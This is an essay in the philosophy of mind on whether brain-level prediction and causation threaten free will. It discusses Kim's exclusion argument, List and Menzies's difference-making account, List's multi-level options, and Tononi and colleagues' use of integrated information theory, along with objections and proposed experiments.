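In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, which would make the dominoes puzzling. Suppose a sealed pipe is full of water and the temperature falls to minus ten. These conditions and the relevant laws, including that water expands with great force when it freezes, imply that the pipe will burst. You can use this argument to predict the burst beforehand or to explain it afterwards.

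If deriving an event from earlier conditions were enough to explain it, an engineer who could derive your key press from the earlier states of your neurons would already have explained it. Your concern for hungry people might then seem to add nothing to the explanation.

The standard counterexample is a flagpole. When the sun is about 27 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre pole casts a shadow about twenty metres long. You can derive the shadow's length from the pole's height and the sun's position, and the height explains the length. You can equally well derive the pole's height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is ten metres tall. Woodward's test gives the right answer here, because sawing the pole in half would shorten the shadow, but removing the shadow with a floodlight wouldn't change the pole's height.

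A barometer is another counterexample of the same kind as the dominoes. A falling reading predicts a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both, so forcing the needle down with your thumb would not bring on a storm.

We can also explain some events that we could not have predicted. Untreated syphilis explains why a patient developed paresis, a late disease of the brain, although most people with untreated syphilis never develop it. The philosopher Michael Scriven used this case against Hempel, who replied that syphilis alone was not an adequate explanation. In 1965 Hempel still held that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but he left open whether every prediction could serve as an explanation.

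Scriven's case also raises some doubt about the claim by Tononi and colleagues that whatever is caused, according to a causal model, can be predicted. The claim is true of reliable dominoes. But when a cause seldom has its effect, the model gives only a low probability, and the sensible forecast is that the effect won't happen.

### From rows to levels

Grasso and colleagues think that many neuroscientists confuse prediction with causation. If you have an accurate model of a network, you can predict whether each neuron will fire next from the state of its inputs. Doing this for every neuron lets you predict the whole network. This can lead people to conclude that the individual neurons do all the causing, a view that Grasso and colleagues call causal reductionism.

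Grasso and colleagues' main counterexample is a simulated frog with two central neurons. One fires when a bug appears on the left, the other when a bug appears on the right, and the frog jumps on the bug. When a large predator appears, both neurons fire and the frog leaps over it. They compare this frog with two simpler frogs side by side, one with only the left-hand neuron and the other with only the right-hand neuron. The predator triggers both neurons, and both frogs escape by luck. According to Grasso and colleagues, a reductionist finds only two separate causes in each case. They think this is right for the two lucky frogs, but that in the single frog the pair of neurons is a further cause, which is triggered by the predator and produces the escape.

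Grasso and colleagues also use a logic gate that switches on when its two inputs match and off when they differ. If each input is on or off at random, knowing one of them leaves the chance that the gate will switch on at 50%, but knowing both is enough to predict what it will do. They conclude that the two inputs together are the cause.

Sánchez-Cañizares (2023) defends the reductionist in *Integrated Information is not Causation*, though he rejects reductionism himself on Aristotelian grounds. He argues that no sensible reductionist ever claimed that each part acts alone or that the effects of parts simply add up. A reductionist account includes the parts and how they actually interact. Both neurons drive the muscles of one body in the single frog, but not in the pair of frogs. A reductionist can describe this physical difference without counting the pair of neurons as an extra cause.

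This reply seems right. The dominoes show that you can predict an event from something that doesn't cause it, but not that a decision causes anything beyond what the neurons cause. The two rows are separate, so you can push L5 and leave its neighbour standing. A decision isn't separate in that way from the neurons that embody it, because nobody could change your decision while leaving every neuron exactly as it was.

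### One raised hand

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this dependence into an argument that decisions and reasons cause nothing. In a passage reproduced in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, he asks: if every physical event has a physical cause, "how is a mental cause also possible?" List and Menzies (2017) extend the argument to free will in *My brain made me do it*.

Suppose you raise your hand at a meeting because you want to ask a question. The argument then goes like this.

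1. The state of your neurons at that moment is sufficient to make your hand go up.
2. Your wish to ask a question is not identical to that neural state but depends on it. The wish could not have been different unless something physical had been different too. (Philosophers say that the wish supervenes on the physical state.)
3. If an event has a sufficient physical cause, nothing else at that moment causes it as well, unless two independent causes happen to coincide, as when two assassins shoot the same man at once.
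4. Your wish and your neural state are not independent in that way, because the neural state guarantees the wish.
5. So your wish does not cause your hand to go up.
6. An act is free only if the person's mental states cause it.
7. So you did not raise your hand freely.

The argument doesn't depend on determinism or on anyone predicting what you will do. The neural state has to be enough to raise your hand, but other events could happen without any cause. List and Menzies also sketch a version in which the neural state only makes the movement very likely. The argument is therefore a separate threat from van Inwagen's consequence argument, and a compatibilist can't ignore it. If it works, reasons don't cause decisions and decisions don't move fingers.

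Some people would deny line 1 and say that an immaterial mind acts on the brain. They would then have to say where in the brain physical causes aren't enough to produce what happens. Others deny line 2 and say that the wish is the neural state, in which case there is only one cause and no other cause for it to exclude. Kim was closer to this position. He aimed the argument at philosophers who want wishes to depend on the brain but be distinct from it, and he thought that intentions could keep their effects if they reduced to something physical. But you might have the same wish again next week with your neurons firing in a different pattern, so the wish can't be identical to today's exact pattern.

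Tononi and colleagues reject the argument because of what their theory of consciousness implies about what exists. List and Menzies accept the ordinary view of neurons but deny line 3.

### The cause as what makes the difference

Their denial rests on a definition of causation, which they set out in an earlier paper. According to List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, a factor F makes the difference to an effect G if two conditions hold across all relevantly similar situations:

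- (i) whenever F is present, G is present;
- (ii) whenever F is absent, G is absent.

They borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a trainer has taught a pigeon to peck only at red things. The pigeon sees a crimson card and pecks. The card's being crimson was sufficient for the peck, but it fails condition (ii) because the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet card. The card's being red meets both conditions.

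A cause can also be too vague. Suppose a drug cures an illness at doses of 150 mg or more but not at smaller ones, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. "A dose above 50 mg" fails condition (i), because 100 mg would not have cured her. "A dose of exactly 150 mg" fails condition (ii), because 200 mg would have. A dose of at least 150 mg made the difference.

For this to work, condition (i) has to cover more than what actually happened. The patient took more than 50 mg and recovered, so "above 50 mg" would satisfy the condition if we looked only at her actual case. List and Menzies therefore depart from David Lewis's theory of "if" sentences, under which only the actual case would matter here. They also include cases that differ from it only in irrelevant ways.

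Their neural example, taken from Woodward, comes from Richard Andersen's laboratory at Caltech. Researchers there recorded single neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A computer program used the recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The program used average firing rates, and many different sequences of spikes produce the same average. A monkey's intention to reach for a particular piece of fruit can therefore occur with many different patterns of firing in the individual neurons.

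We can apply this to your hand with a deliberately crude model. Suppose that deciding to raise it consists in a group of 100 neurons firing more than 50 times a second on average, and that your hand goes up exactly when their average is above 50. This time, neuron 7 fires 70 times a second and neuron 8 fires 40 times. If we swapped only those two rates, the exact pattern would be different, but the average would be the same, so you would still have decided to raise your hand and it would still go up. The exact pattern therefore fails condition (ii). If the average dropped below 50, you would not have decided to raise your hand and it would stay on the table, so the decision passes both conditions.

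Here the exclusion works in the opposite direction from the one Kim had in mind, because the decision makes the difference rather than its exact neural pattern. List and Menzies think this happens only when the effect would have followed however the neurons had embodied the decision. Swapping the two neurons might change the millisecond at which your hand left the table. If it would, the neural detail matters when we explain that timing. Whether a decision or a neural pattern is the cause depends on facts about the brain and on which effect we want to explain.

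Kim's defenders can reply that they meant a different kind of causation, in which a cause produces its effect, as one domino knocks over the next. In that sense, the particular neurons, firing as they did, seem to produce the action on their own. List and Menzies have the stronger argument about freedom, because when we ask whether a man hit someone deliberately, we care more about whether he would have done it without the intention than about how the signal reached his arm.

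The crude model also shows a weakness in the test. "More than 50 spikes a second on average" describes neurons just as much as the exact pattern does, so the test favours a coarse description over a fine one but doesn't by itself favour a mental description over a neural one. If the decision is just that average, Kim can say that it has been reduced to something physical, as he recommended. If the decision is something further that always accompanies the average, both pass the test. Either way, the decision is still one of the causes of the movement, which is what the compatibilist needed.

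The test also doesn't show which reason made the difference. *Mind Causality*, which approaches these questions from computational neuroscience, argues that a description of the brain's computations may be more accurate than the person's own account, because people sometimes confabulate. You may sincerely say that you raised your hand to ask a question when you really wanted the chairman to notice you. In that case, a different motive caused you to raise your hand, so the example isn't evidence that motives never cause actions.

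Scott Sehon avoids the competition between causes in another way. He thinks that reasons explain actions by giving their purpose, and that this explanation isn't causal. In *No Easy Compatibilism*, Cyr and Gilley (2025) test his view with a story by Alfred Mele. Whenever a man called Norm is about to carry out an intention, Martians take over his body with rays and make it do what he intended. He can't tell, and if he changes his mind, they let go at once. Sehon's account implies that Norm acts freely, since his behaviour fits his goals. Cyr and Gilley answer that, given his intentions, Norm is bound to behave as he does.

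Norm is also a problem for List and Menzies. His intention to raise his arm meets both of their conditions, because the arm goes up when he has the intention and stays down when he doesn't. Yet it is doubtful that Norm is the one raising it. Making a difference may therefore be necessary for control but not enough. One could add Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the intention work through the person's own mechanism.

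*Can Physics Make Us Free?* makes a more general criticism, but first presents the case for difference-making sympathetically. The early state of the universe and the laws of nature are together sufficient for your hand to go up, but also for everything else that happens today. Most of that early state made no difference to your hand. Pearl goes further by saying that if a model includes the whole universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nobody is left outside to intervene. So we should look for the cause of the raised hand among your wishes and beliefs, not in the early state of the universe.

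But incompatibilists accept that decisions have effects. They ask whether you were free to make the decision. Van Inwagen's argument requires only that the past and the laws of nature *entail* what you do, which can be true even if the early universe did not *cause* you to do anything.

### Open options in a deterministic world

List agrees with incompatibilists that a free person must have more than one option, and he doesn't think the traditional compatibilist account of options is good enough. List (2022) considers an improved version by the legal philosopher Michael Moore in *Mechanical Choices*. On Moore's version, you could have done otherwise if you would have acted otherwise had you chosen to, and would have chosen otherwise had you wanted to badly enough. The second clause is meant to exclude people such as addicts, who could not bring themselves to choose otherwise. List objects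 that both clauses can be true of someone for whom doing anything else was strictly impossible, because they describe what would have happened in circumstances that may never have been open to that person.

List argues instead that options can be open at one level of description and closed at another. Imagine a long strip of paper printed with digits, sliding past a window that shows one digit at a time. The whole strip, together with the rule that it moves one place each second, fixes every digit that will appear. But if we describe the system only by the digit in the window, say a 3, the next digit is open, because some strips with a 3 in that position have a 1 next and others have a 7.

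In List's proposal, the strip corresponds to the complete physical state of the world, and the window to your psychological state. Many physical states could underlie exactly the same wishes, beliefs and thoughts. By strict physical law, some of them lead you to give to hunger relief and others to cancer research. Your psychological state therefore leaves both futures open, although each physical state allows only one. List illustrates this in The Brains Blog's *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* with a toy system that runs through six moments and has up to three physical states underlying each higher-level state.

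The toy system shows only that this combination is logically possible. To argue that people are actually like this, List points to psychology and economics, which explain what people do by comparing the option they took with others they could have taken. He thinks that if our best explanations require something, and it fits with the rest of science, we have good reason to believe it is real. Physicists believe in particles on the same grounds. He also denies that open options amount to randomness, because a person can have two options and take one for an intelligible reason.

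List concedes that we would lack free will of this kind if human psychology turned out to be deterministic, so high-level prediction threatens his account more than Hume's or Fischer's. Suppose that your friend could infer your choice with certainty, every time, from your values and beliefs alone. Fischer could still call the choice free. To call it free, List would have to say that you had another option, though you were never going to take it, as he says of Luther. He can say this only if the best psychological theory still includes that option as possible, even though it is never needed to predict what you do.

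The most common objection is that the openness only reflects our ignorance. List has compared human agency to the weather, which meteorologists describe with probabilities. Why Evolution Is True's *More about Christian List's confusing views of free will* (2019) replies that the weather is deterministic, leaving aside any quantum effects. Jesús Zamora, a reader of List's post on The Brains Blog, adds that two exact physical copies of the atmosphere would produce exactly the same weather. He says that if temperature and pressure readings don't settle whether it will rain tomorrow, the readings are incomplete.

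List replies that the objection only repeats his assumption that the physical level is deterministic. Whether the higher level is deterministic depends only on higher-level states, which leave the future open. He also argues that there may be no bottom level. He and Marcus Pivato have described a coherent, though hypothetical, world with infinitely many levels that alternate between deterministic and indeterministic. In such a world, nobody could appeal to the lowest level to settle whether the future is "really" open.

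He is right about the definition. But the next digit on the strip is already printed, and he hasn't answered whether a 7 could appear next on this strip.

### What has to stay fixed

Cyr and Gilley turn that complaint into an argument. Your psychological state could have had a different physical basis that would have led to a different choice, but its actual basis led to the choice you made. If we keep the whole physical past and the laws of nature fixed, only one choice can follow, because your psychology depends on the physical facts. They compare List's model to a video game in which two outcomes seem possible to the player, although the code now running can produce only one.

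List can restore the second option by keeping only your psychological past fixed and letting the physical past vary. Cyr and Gilley point out that this resembles a traditional compatibilist reply to van Inwagen, which also lets the past vary. That reply is respectable, but it conflicts with what most people think, which is that what they can do now depends on everything that has already happened. Cyr and Gilley argue that List's view has the same problem and that he doesn't acknowledge it. To make progress, he would need an independent reason to think that facts about neurons and particles don't limit what a person can do.

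List replies to van Inwagen that the consequence argument mixes levels, because it combines statements about particles with claims about what people have a choice about. Cyr and Gilley don't find the mixture objectionable. It makes sense to say that nobody has a choice about whether there is beer in the fridge, and it makes just as much sense to ask whether anyone has a choice about whether there is an electron in a particle collider. Somebody may well have that choice if pressing a button put the electron there.

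This is a strong criticism, but it does not prove that the physical past must stay fixed. List could reply that when people ask what someone was able to do, they have never meant to hold the exact state of every particle fixed. If you can play the piano, you can play it now, whatever the exact state of your neurons while you sit reading. This reply is plausible for general abilities, but less convincing for whether you could have chosen differently at a particular moment, which is what incompatibilists are asking.

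Peck (2018), in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*, also concludes that List's options are as hypothetical as those of the compatibilists List criticises. He then objects that List's two ideas conflict. Suppose there are two worlds in which you have had exactly the same thoughts and wishes up to now, but you give to hunger relief in one and to cancer research in the other. Your earlier psychology can't explain the different choices, because it is the same in both worlds. The worlds differ in their physical details, so those details seem to have made the difference.

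List and Menzies's condition (i) requires that the decision follow whenever your reasons are present. If your options were open in List's sense, the same reasons could have come before the opposite decision, so your reasons fail condition (i) and are not the difference-maker for your decision. The decision can still cause your finger to move, since the remaining neural details may not matter once you have decided.

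List might relax the condition and say that your reasons only have to make the decision much more likely. Your reasons could then cause the decision while leaving the alternative open, but List would face the same objection about control as Kane.

Someone who agrees with Fischer that responsibility doesn't require alternatives needn't relax anything. She can say that your reasons settled the decision, so you would always have given to hunger relief if you had those reasons and would not have given if you lacked them.

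## A computer that simulates your brain while you choose

Suppose you take four seconds to choose between the two charities. At the start, an engineer copies the state of every neuron in your brain into a computer that simulates your brain at four times its normal speed. After one second the screen shows "left". Three seconds later you press the left key, for hunger relief, believing that you have just made up your mind. The room is quiet and nobody interrupts you, so the engineer didn't need to account for outside events.

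No computer can yet simulate your brain while you choose. Tononi and colleagues think that your choice would be free even if one could, and in a stronger sense than most compatibilists claim. They published their essay *Only what exists can cause* in 2022. In a revision from 2025 or later, they changed "true" free will to "genuine" free will but kept the same argument.

People who find the simulation alarming usually assume that neurons are what really exists, and that your thoughts and decisions follow from what the neurons do. Tononi and colleagues agree that the alarm would be justified if this were right, because neurons don't have choices. But they reject the assumption based on integrated information theory (IIT), the theory of consciousness that Tononi has developed since 2004.

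### What exists, according to IIT

IIT starts from experience rather than the brain. You can't be wrong that you are having an experience, even if you are wrong about the table in front of you. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) list five properties that they think every possible experience has. An experience exists for the person who has it. It is this particular experience and no other. It is a single whole, so you could not have the left half while somebody else has the right half. It has definite limits, and it has a structure, as in the experience of a hand lying on a book.

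The next step is to ask what a physical thing would need in order to have these properties. IIT defines physical existence as cause-effect power, meaning that a thing exists physically if it can affect other things and be affected by them. An experimenter could check this by manipulating it. To exist for itself, a system must have this power over itself and have it as a whole.

Two pairs of lamps show what "as a whole" means. In the first pair, each lamp copies the other's state once a second. In the second pair, each lamp copies its own previous state. All four lamps start on and stay on, so nobody watching could tell the pairs apart. If we cut every connection between the two lamps in a pair and replace the missing signals with coin tosses, the second pair carries on as before, because it is just two separate lamps that exchange no signals. In the first pair, the chance that both lamps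 will be on a second later drops from 100% to 25%. The first pair is irreducible because dividing it weakens its power over its own future. IIT's measure of irreducibility, integrated information, uses whichever cut makes the least difference.

Many overlapping sets of neurons in your brain are irreducible to some degree, including the back of the cortex, any half of it, and perhaps the whole brain. IIT adds a rule that only the set with the most integrated information can exist for itself. Otherwise, Tononi and colleagues say, the same neurons would support several entities "for free". They think the winner in a waking person is a large set of neurons, or groups of neurons, mostly towards the back of the cortex. That set's cause-effect power, worked out in full, is your experience at that moment, and you are the entity that has it.

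The scale with the most integrated information need not be the smallest, so atoms do not automatically have more than neurons, or neurons more than people. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2018) showed that simple model systems can have more integrated information when described in larger units than when described in their smallest parts.

This leads to the claim on which the argument about free will depends. If you exist as this large entity, the neurons that make it up do not also exist, either as neurons or as small entities of their own. They exist only for an observer who measures and manipulates them. The same is true of tables, planets and your own body, which Tononi and colleagues regard as collections of tiny entities, or "ontological dust". In dreamless sleep, the large entity breaks up and the small ones exist in its place. Tononi and Boly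 apply this to conversation, saying that when I speak to you, I am the one speaking, not my neurons.

### IIT's reply to the exclusion argument

Kim argued that if physical causes fully account for what you do, your decision causes nothing. Most of his opponents try to show that the decision can be a cause alongside the neurons. Tononi and colleagues accept that only one of them can be the cause, but they say it is the decision. They argue that only what exists can cause, and that what exists is your experience of having a decisive reason, followed by your experience of deciding. In their view, the neurons do not exist in the required sense, so they cannot be the cause.

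Suppose your hand goes up at a meeting because you want to ask a question. Tononi and colleagues expect that tracing the causes back would lead to your conscious decision. If your hand went up during dreamless sleep because of a burst of activity in your spinal cord, they expect that the trace would lead only to scattered tiny entities. They compare the second case to a rock rolling into an empty car, which they consider strictly "dust causing dust", although they don't object to people saying that the rock wrecked the car.

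They think that views like List's, which keep the neurons and add decisions at a higher level, leave you "carried along for the ride". They add that if your neurons do all the causing, you have never solved a problem or answered a question either, and that hardly anyone worries about this. The comparison is good, but it can support the opposite conclusion. Most people accept that you worked out a sum and that your neurons were active while you did it. If both can be true of sums, perhaps both can be true of choices, without anyone having to deny that neurons exist.

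*Integrated Information Theory 4.0 is both Weakly Panpsychist and Strongly Dualist*, a paper in the Journal of NeuroPhilosophy, argues that IIT counts causes twice, because each brain state produces the next and a conscious state is supposed to move the brain as well. This objection fails because IIT allows only one cause here, and Tononi and colleagues themselves reject the two-layer picture. The paper's better objection is that the argument is circular. IIT starts from the existence of your experience, which you can't doubt, then redefines existence in physical terms as the power to cause, and concludes that experience causes. Someone who doubted that consciousness causes anything would not have accepted that definition.

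IIT's supporters can answer that the link between experience and cause-effect power is a hypothesis, which people should judge by how well it explains the facts about consciousness. That defense is fair, but it means we can be no more confident that your decision excludes your neurons than we are that IIT is true.

IIT might also help with Kim's problem in a less drastic way. *What Does 'Information' Mean in Integrated Information Theory?* mentions Matthew Baxendale and Garrett Mindt's attempt to solve the problem by combining IIT with an account of causation based on interventions, like Woodward's.

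### Four requirements, and two kinds of fork

Being conscious is not enough for free will, so Tononi and colleagues add four requirements.

To choose freely, you must first be able to imagine alternatives. A woman driving down an empty highway, absorbed in the radio, is conscious and in control of the car, but the question of freedom arises only when she wonders whether to turn left for home or right for a snack. Second, you must be able to choose for reasons. Someone whose upbringing has drilled the right answer into him may see the alternatives and still pick one automatically. (You needn't go through your reasons every time, provided that you have thought about them before and could do so again.) Third, you must make the decision yourself. If somebody aims a magnetic field at the relevant neurons just as you are about to vote, and this determines your choice, the vote does not express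 your will. Finally, you must be able to carry the decision out. A man who resolves to stop drinking but cannot resist the urge lacks this control.

A compatibilist could accept all four requirements. The reasons requirement resembles Fischer and Ravizza's receptivity, and the control requirement resembles their reactivity. The compulsive hand-washer described earlier fails the control requirement, since she can see why she ought to stop but keeps washing.

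IIT also offers a new way to define compulsion. Tononi and colleagues count an overwhelming urge as external to you if it arises in your brain but outside the large entity that is your experience. This would give compatibilists the boundary they have had trouble drawing, but it may be in the wrong place. The hand-washer's urge is a compulsion even though she feels it vividly, which makes it part of her experience.

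None of the four requirements is about whether the future is open. Tononi and colleagues distinguish a fork in the road, where the world could go either of two ways, from a fork in the mind, where you have two options in a single thought. They draw the fork in the mind as a Y to show that both branches exist now, at the same time. Determinism rules out forks in the road but not forks in the mind. And even if chance events in the driver's brain could make her turn either way, she wouldn't be choosing until she thought of both turnings.

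Incompatibilists will say that thinking of two options is not the same as having them. Suppose a man wonders whether to leave a room, not knowing that somebody has locked the door, and decides to stay. He considers two options, weighs his reasons, decides, and does what he decided. So he seems to meet all four requirements, although he could not have left. Anyone persuaded by Frankfurt's examples can accept that he stays freely, but those who think that freedom requires real alternatives will reply that considering two options is not enough.

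Tononi and colleagues do give open futures one role. They think the smallest units in nature must behave with some indeterminism, because IIT requires it, and that this keeps the long-run future from being fixed in advance. If you decide to study medicine, your studies will change the connections in your brain, and with them your values and later choices. In an undetermined world, they say, you can steer the future through such choices and so become responsible for who you are. This is hard to reconcile with their view that chance would add nothing to your freedom in a single choice, and they don't explain why it should add something over many. If determinism were true, studying medicine would still change you, and you would still have done it for your own reasons.

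### The shortcut

Tononi and colleagues, like Hume and Mill, think high-level prediction is compatible with free choice, since it works only because your reasons produce your choices. If your reasons are strong, you should freely choose the same thing whenever the same circumstances arise.

The engineer's computer needs a different answer, because the calculation never refers to reasons. Its model specifies how each neuron responds to its inputs. Tononi and colleagues argue that if the model is accurate, a researcher could use it to do three things:

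1. work out which sets of neurons are irreducible, and so what exists;
2. work out which earlier states caused which later ones;
3. predict what will happen next.

A model good enough for the first two tasks will also be good at the third, prediction, but prediction alone doesn't require the first two. The engineer can use what Tononi and colleagues call a shortcut, which is to take each neuron in turn, look up its inputs, apply its rule and write down its next state, then do the same for the next moment.

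Two more lamps, based on an example in *What Caused What?* (2019), show what the engineer skips. Every second, lamp X comes on if at least one of the two lamps was on a second earlier, and lamp Y comes on only if both were. X is now on and Y is off. Applying each rule once is enough to predict the next state. X will be on because at least one lamp is on now, and Y will be off because they are not both on.

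To find what caused the new state, with X on and Y off, the method treats all four possible earlier states as equally likely and measures how strongly the new state indicates the actual earlier one.

| Earlier state (X, Y) | Fits "X is now on" | Fits "Y is now off" | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | no | yes | no |
| on, off | yes | yes | yes |
| off, on | yes | yes | yes |
| on, on | yes | no | no |

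Three earlier states could have led to X being on now, and X was on in two of them, so the chance that X was on is 2/3. Similarly, since Y is off now, the chance that Y was off is 2/3. If we treat these as two separate facts and multiply, the chance that the earlier state was "on, off" is 4/9, or about 44%. But if we take the two facts together, only two earlier states are possible, and the chance is 1/2. The difference between the two, log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.444), is 0.17 bits. Since this is more than zero, the method counts the pair's earlier state as a cause of its later state, in addition to whatever caused each lamp's state separately.

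Now suppose each lamp takes its inputs from its own pair of switches, with the first switch in each pair on and the second off. The rules are the same as before, so X is again on and Y is again off. Given that X is on, the chance that its first switch was on is 2/3. Given that Y is off, the chance that its second switch was off is also 2/3. We learn nothing about one lamp's switches from the other lamp's state, so the chance that both switches were set as they were is 4/9 whether we take the two facts separately or together. The difference is zero, so there is no joint cause. The engineer uses the same two rules to forecast the lamps under both wirings, and the forecasts are equally accurate.

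So we can't tell from a correct forecast whether the lamps' states have a joint cause. This result is limited, though, because the two cases differ in their wiring, which the engineer's model includes. A reductionist of the kind Sánchez-Cañizares defends can also say that the lamps share their inputs in one case and not in the other, without calling the pair an extra cause.

In a footnote, Tononi and colleagues apply the same idea to the cerebellum, which has many more neurons than the cortex. People can lose it without losing consciousness, and IIT attributes this to the cerebellum's wiring, which does not form one large irreducible system. A simulated cerebellum would predict a real one as well as your simulation predicts you. Yet according to IIT, neither the simulated cerebellum nor the real one would exist for itself or cause anything. The engineer could therefore predict both your brain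 and a cerebellum perfectly without learning that only your brain was part of someone's conscious experience.

Tononi and colleagues conclude that you are right to feel alienated in front of the screen, because the simulated neurons are "not me". But your friend's opinion of you is not you either, and it doesn't make you feel like a puppet. People are more likely disturbed by the thought that their real neurons had already determined the choice. The shortcut argument doesn't remove that thought, and they rely on the rest of IIT to do so.

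### Objections to IIT

IIT's supporters say the five properties of experience are impossible to deny, because no one can imagine an experience that lacks one of them. Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026), in *We need to explain subjective experience*, object that introspection is a weak foundation for this claim, and that IIT's supporters have ignored a long tradition of more careful methods for studying experience. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, are more sympathetic. They find all the properties obvious except the claim that experience has definite limits, with no larger or smaller experiences going on at the same time. They still call it a reasonable assumption. The argument about free will depends on this property, which is the basis for the rule that only one of several overlapping systems exists. Without that rule, you and your neurons could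 both exist, and Kim's problem would return.

The rule also makes the existence of a conscious system depend on what lies outside it, an objection that Barrett and colleagues credit to the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch. Suppose surgeons connected your cortex to a device, and the combined system had slightly more integrated information than your cortex alone. You would stop existing as a separate entity, and your decision would stop being the cause of your key press, even if all your neurons kept firing exactly as before. Barrett and colleagues reply that experience can exist for itself, independently of any observer's point of view, and still be affected by surrounding matter. This may remove the contradiction, but it is still odd that a choice could stop being yours without any change in how you made it.

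Tononi and colleagues also deny that your neurons exist as such. But if a surgeon stimulates one of them and you change your mind about the charities, the natural explanation is that the neuron's firing made a difference. IIT depends on such manipulations, since researchers would have to carry them out to discover which neurons form an irreducible system. Tononi and colleagues say that neurons are an "operational basis", something an observer can use to work out what exists. Signorelli and colleagues trace this view to IIT's founding assumption that physical things exist only in relation to some consciousness. They also quote a passage from IIT's reference wiki in which atoms continue to exist as constituents of a larger entity. This is difficult to reconcile with the statement that your neurons do not also exist.

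Nobody has identified the most irreducible system in a real brain. Fifty neurons have about a million billion subsets, and IIT also requires comparisons across different sizes of unit and lengths of time. The structure that IIT identifies with an experience grows quickly too. By Tononi and Boly's figures, it can have at most 10 components in a system of two units, but 32,782 in a system of four. *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) concludes that researchers could never calculate Φ, IIT's measure of the amount of consciousness, for a human being. Tononi and colleagues answer that a system doesn't need to measure itself to be the most irreducible one.

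That answer is reasonable if the only problem is the length of the calculation, but Barrett and colleagues argue that a brain has no definite Φ to calculate. The formulas need the probability of each next state given the present state alone, and in most descriptions of a brain the next state also depends on earlier ones. For example, a neuron that has just fired needs a moment to recover, so knowing which neurons are firing now is not enough to determine which can fire next. Researchers have therefore used stand-ins for Φ, just as economists use national income as a rough guide to living standards. The most successful one measures how varied the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is. The response is reliably less varied in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than when people are awake, as IIT predicts, and doctors have used the measure to assess patients with brain injuries.

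This is a real achievement, but Barrett and colleagues point out that it fits a weaker version of IIT just as well, in which integration merely accompanies consciousness. The weaker version implies nothing about whether neurons exist, so this evidence does not support the part of IIT that the argument about free will depends on.

The argument over IIT's standing became public in September 2023, when 124 researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. They wanted the label to apply until "the theory as a whole" could be tested, according to Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*. In 2025, Klincewicz and colleagues argued at length that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that the attack exposed a crisis in the rival view that consciousness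 is a matter of computation. They also said that the letter "had much fervor and little fact", according to The New York Times (2025). Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) took neither side in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* and looked for lessons for the field.

In the meantime, the largest direct test had given a mixed result. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, had supporters of IIT and its main rival agree on their predictions in advance, then recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images. Some areas at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the image was visible, as IIT predicted, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchronisation between areas in that region that IIT also predicted. The rival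 theory failed some of its own predictions. Klincewicz and colleagues think that experiments of this kind never test IIT's core claims. This one certainly did not test the claim that matters here, because neither outcome would have shown whether neurons exist as such.

### The experiments they propose

Tononi and colleagues want to test their account of free will by comparing four ways of producing the same hand movement.

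| How the hand comes to move | Where the cause should begin, according to IIT |
|---|---|
| A tap on the biceps tendon triggers a reflex | Outside the conscious system |
| A magnetic pulse stimulates the motor cortex | Outside the conscious system |
| The person moves whenever they feel the urge | In a small part of the conscious system, with low causal strength |
| The person moves after deliberating about which charity to support | In a large part of the conscious system, with high causal strength |

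They would use brain scans, scalp electrodes and, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull. The fourth condition uses the choices that Maoz and colleagues gave their volunteers. Tononi and colleagues also suggest experiments on small simulated agents, where researchers could calculate exactly how much of an action the agent itself caused.

The first two predictions are not very risky. Physiologists already know that a tendon reflex runs through the spinal cord, and in the second condition the experimenter chooses where the movement starts. Comparing an urge with a deliberate choice would be more informative, especially about where the cause of each begins. Tononi and Boly place the conscious system mainly at the back of the cortex. They describe the prefrontal cortex, at the front, as a "switchboard" that handles goals and sequences of steps but is ill suited to being part of that system.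 If the cause of a deliberate donation began in the prefrontal cortex, IIT would imply that you did not cause the donation. IIT's supporters would then have to revise their map of the conscious system or accept that you did not give freely, even though you had reasoned carefully.

Even if all four predictions came true, they would also fit other views. Someone who thinks that neurons exist and cause things would also expect a considered choice to involve more of the conscious brain than a sudden urge. And nobody can calculate IIT's quantities for a real brain, so the experimenters would again have to use stand-ins.

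The revised essay gives no results for the four-way comparison. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Measuring Causation* describes a related project, which Albantakis led from 2021 to the end of 2023. The project started from the complaint that a reductionist idea of causation leads people to infer "my neurons made me do it."

### What a compatibilist can keep

A compatibilist who thinks IIT is false can still accept the shortcut argument and the four requirements for free will. She can agree that the engineer's forecast comes from updating neurons one at a time, and that its accuracy doesn't show whether your reasons caused your choice. She can add that the computer didn't cause your choice, because you would still have pressed the left key if the engineer had unplugged it after half a second.

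But the shortcut argument helps the compatibilist less than it helps Tononi and colleagues. You can predict what the right-hand row of dominoes will do by watching the left-hand row, which is not among its causes. The engineer's model instead copies the process that moves your finger, and it succeeds because your neurons affect one another in the way it specifies. Some people will conclude that such a model leaves nothing to add. *A Deflationary Account of Information in Terms of Probability* argues similarly that a complete physical description of domino tiles leaves no room for a further thing called information. To resist the same conclusion about reasons, the compatibilist needs a separate argument that reasons are causes. She could use List and Menzies's test, or say that your reasons are states of your brain.

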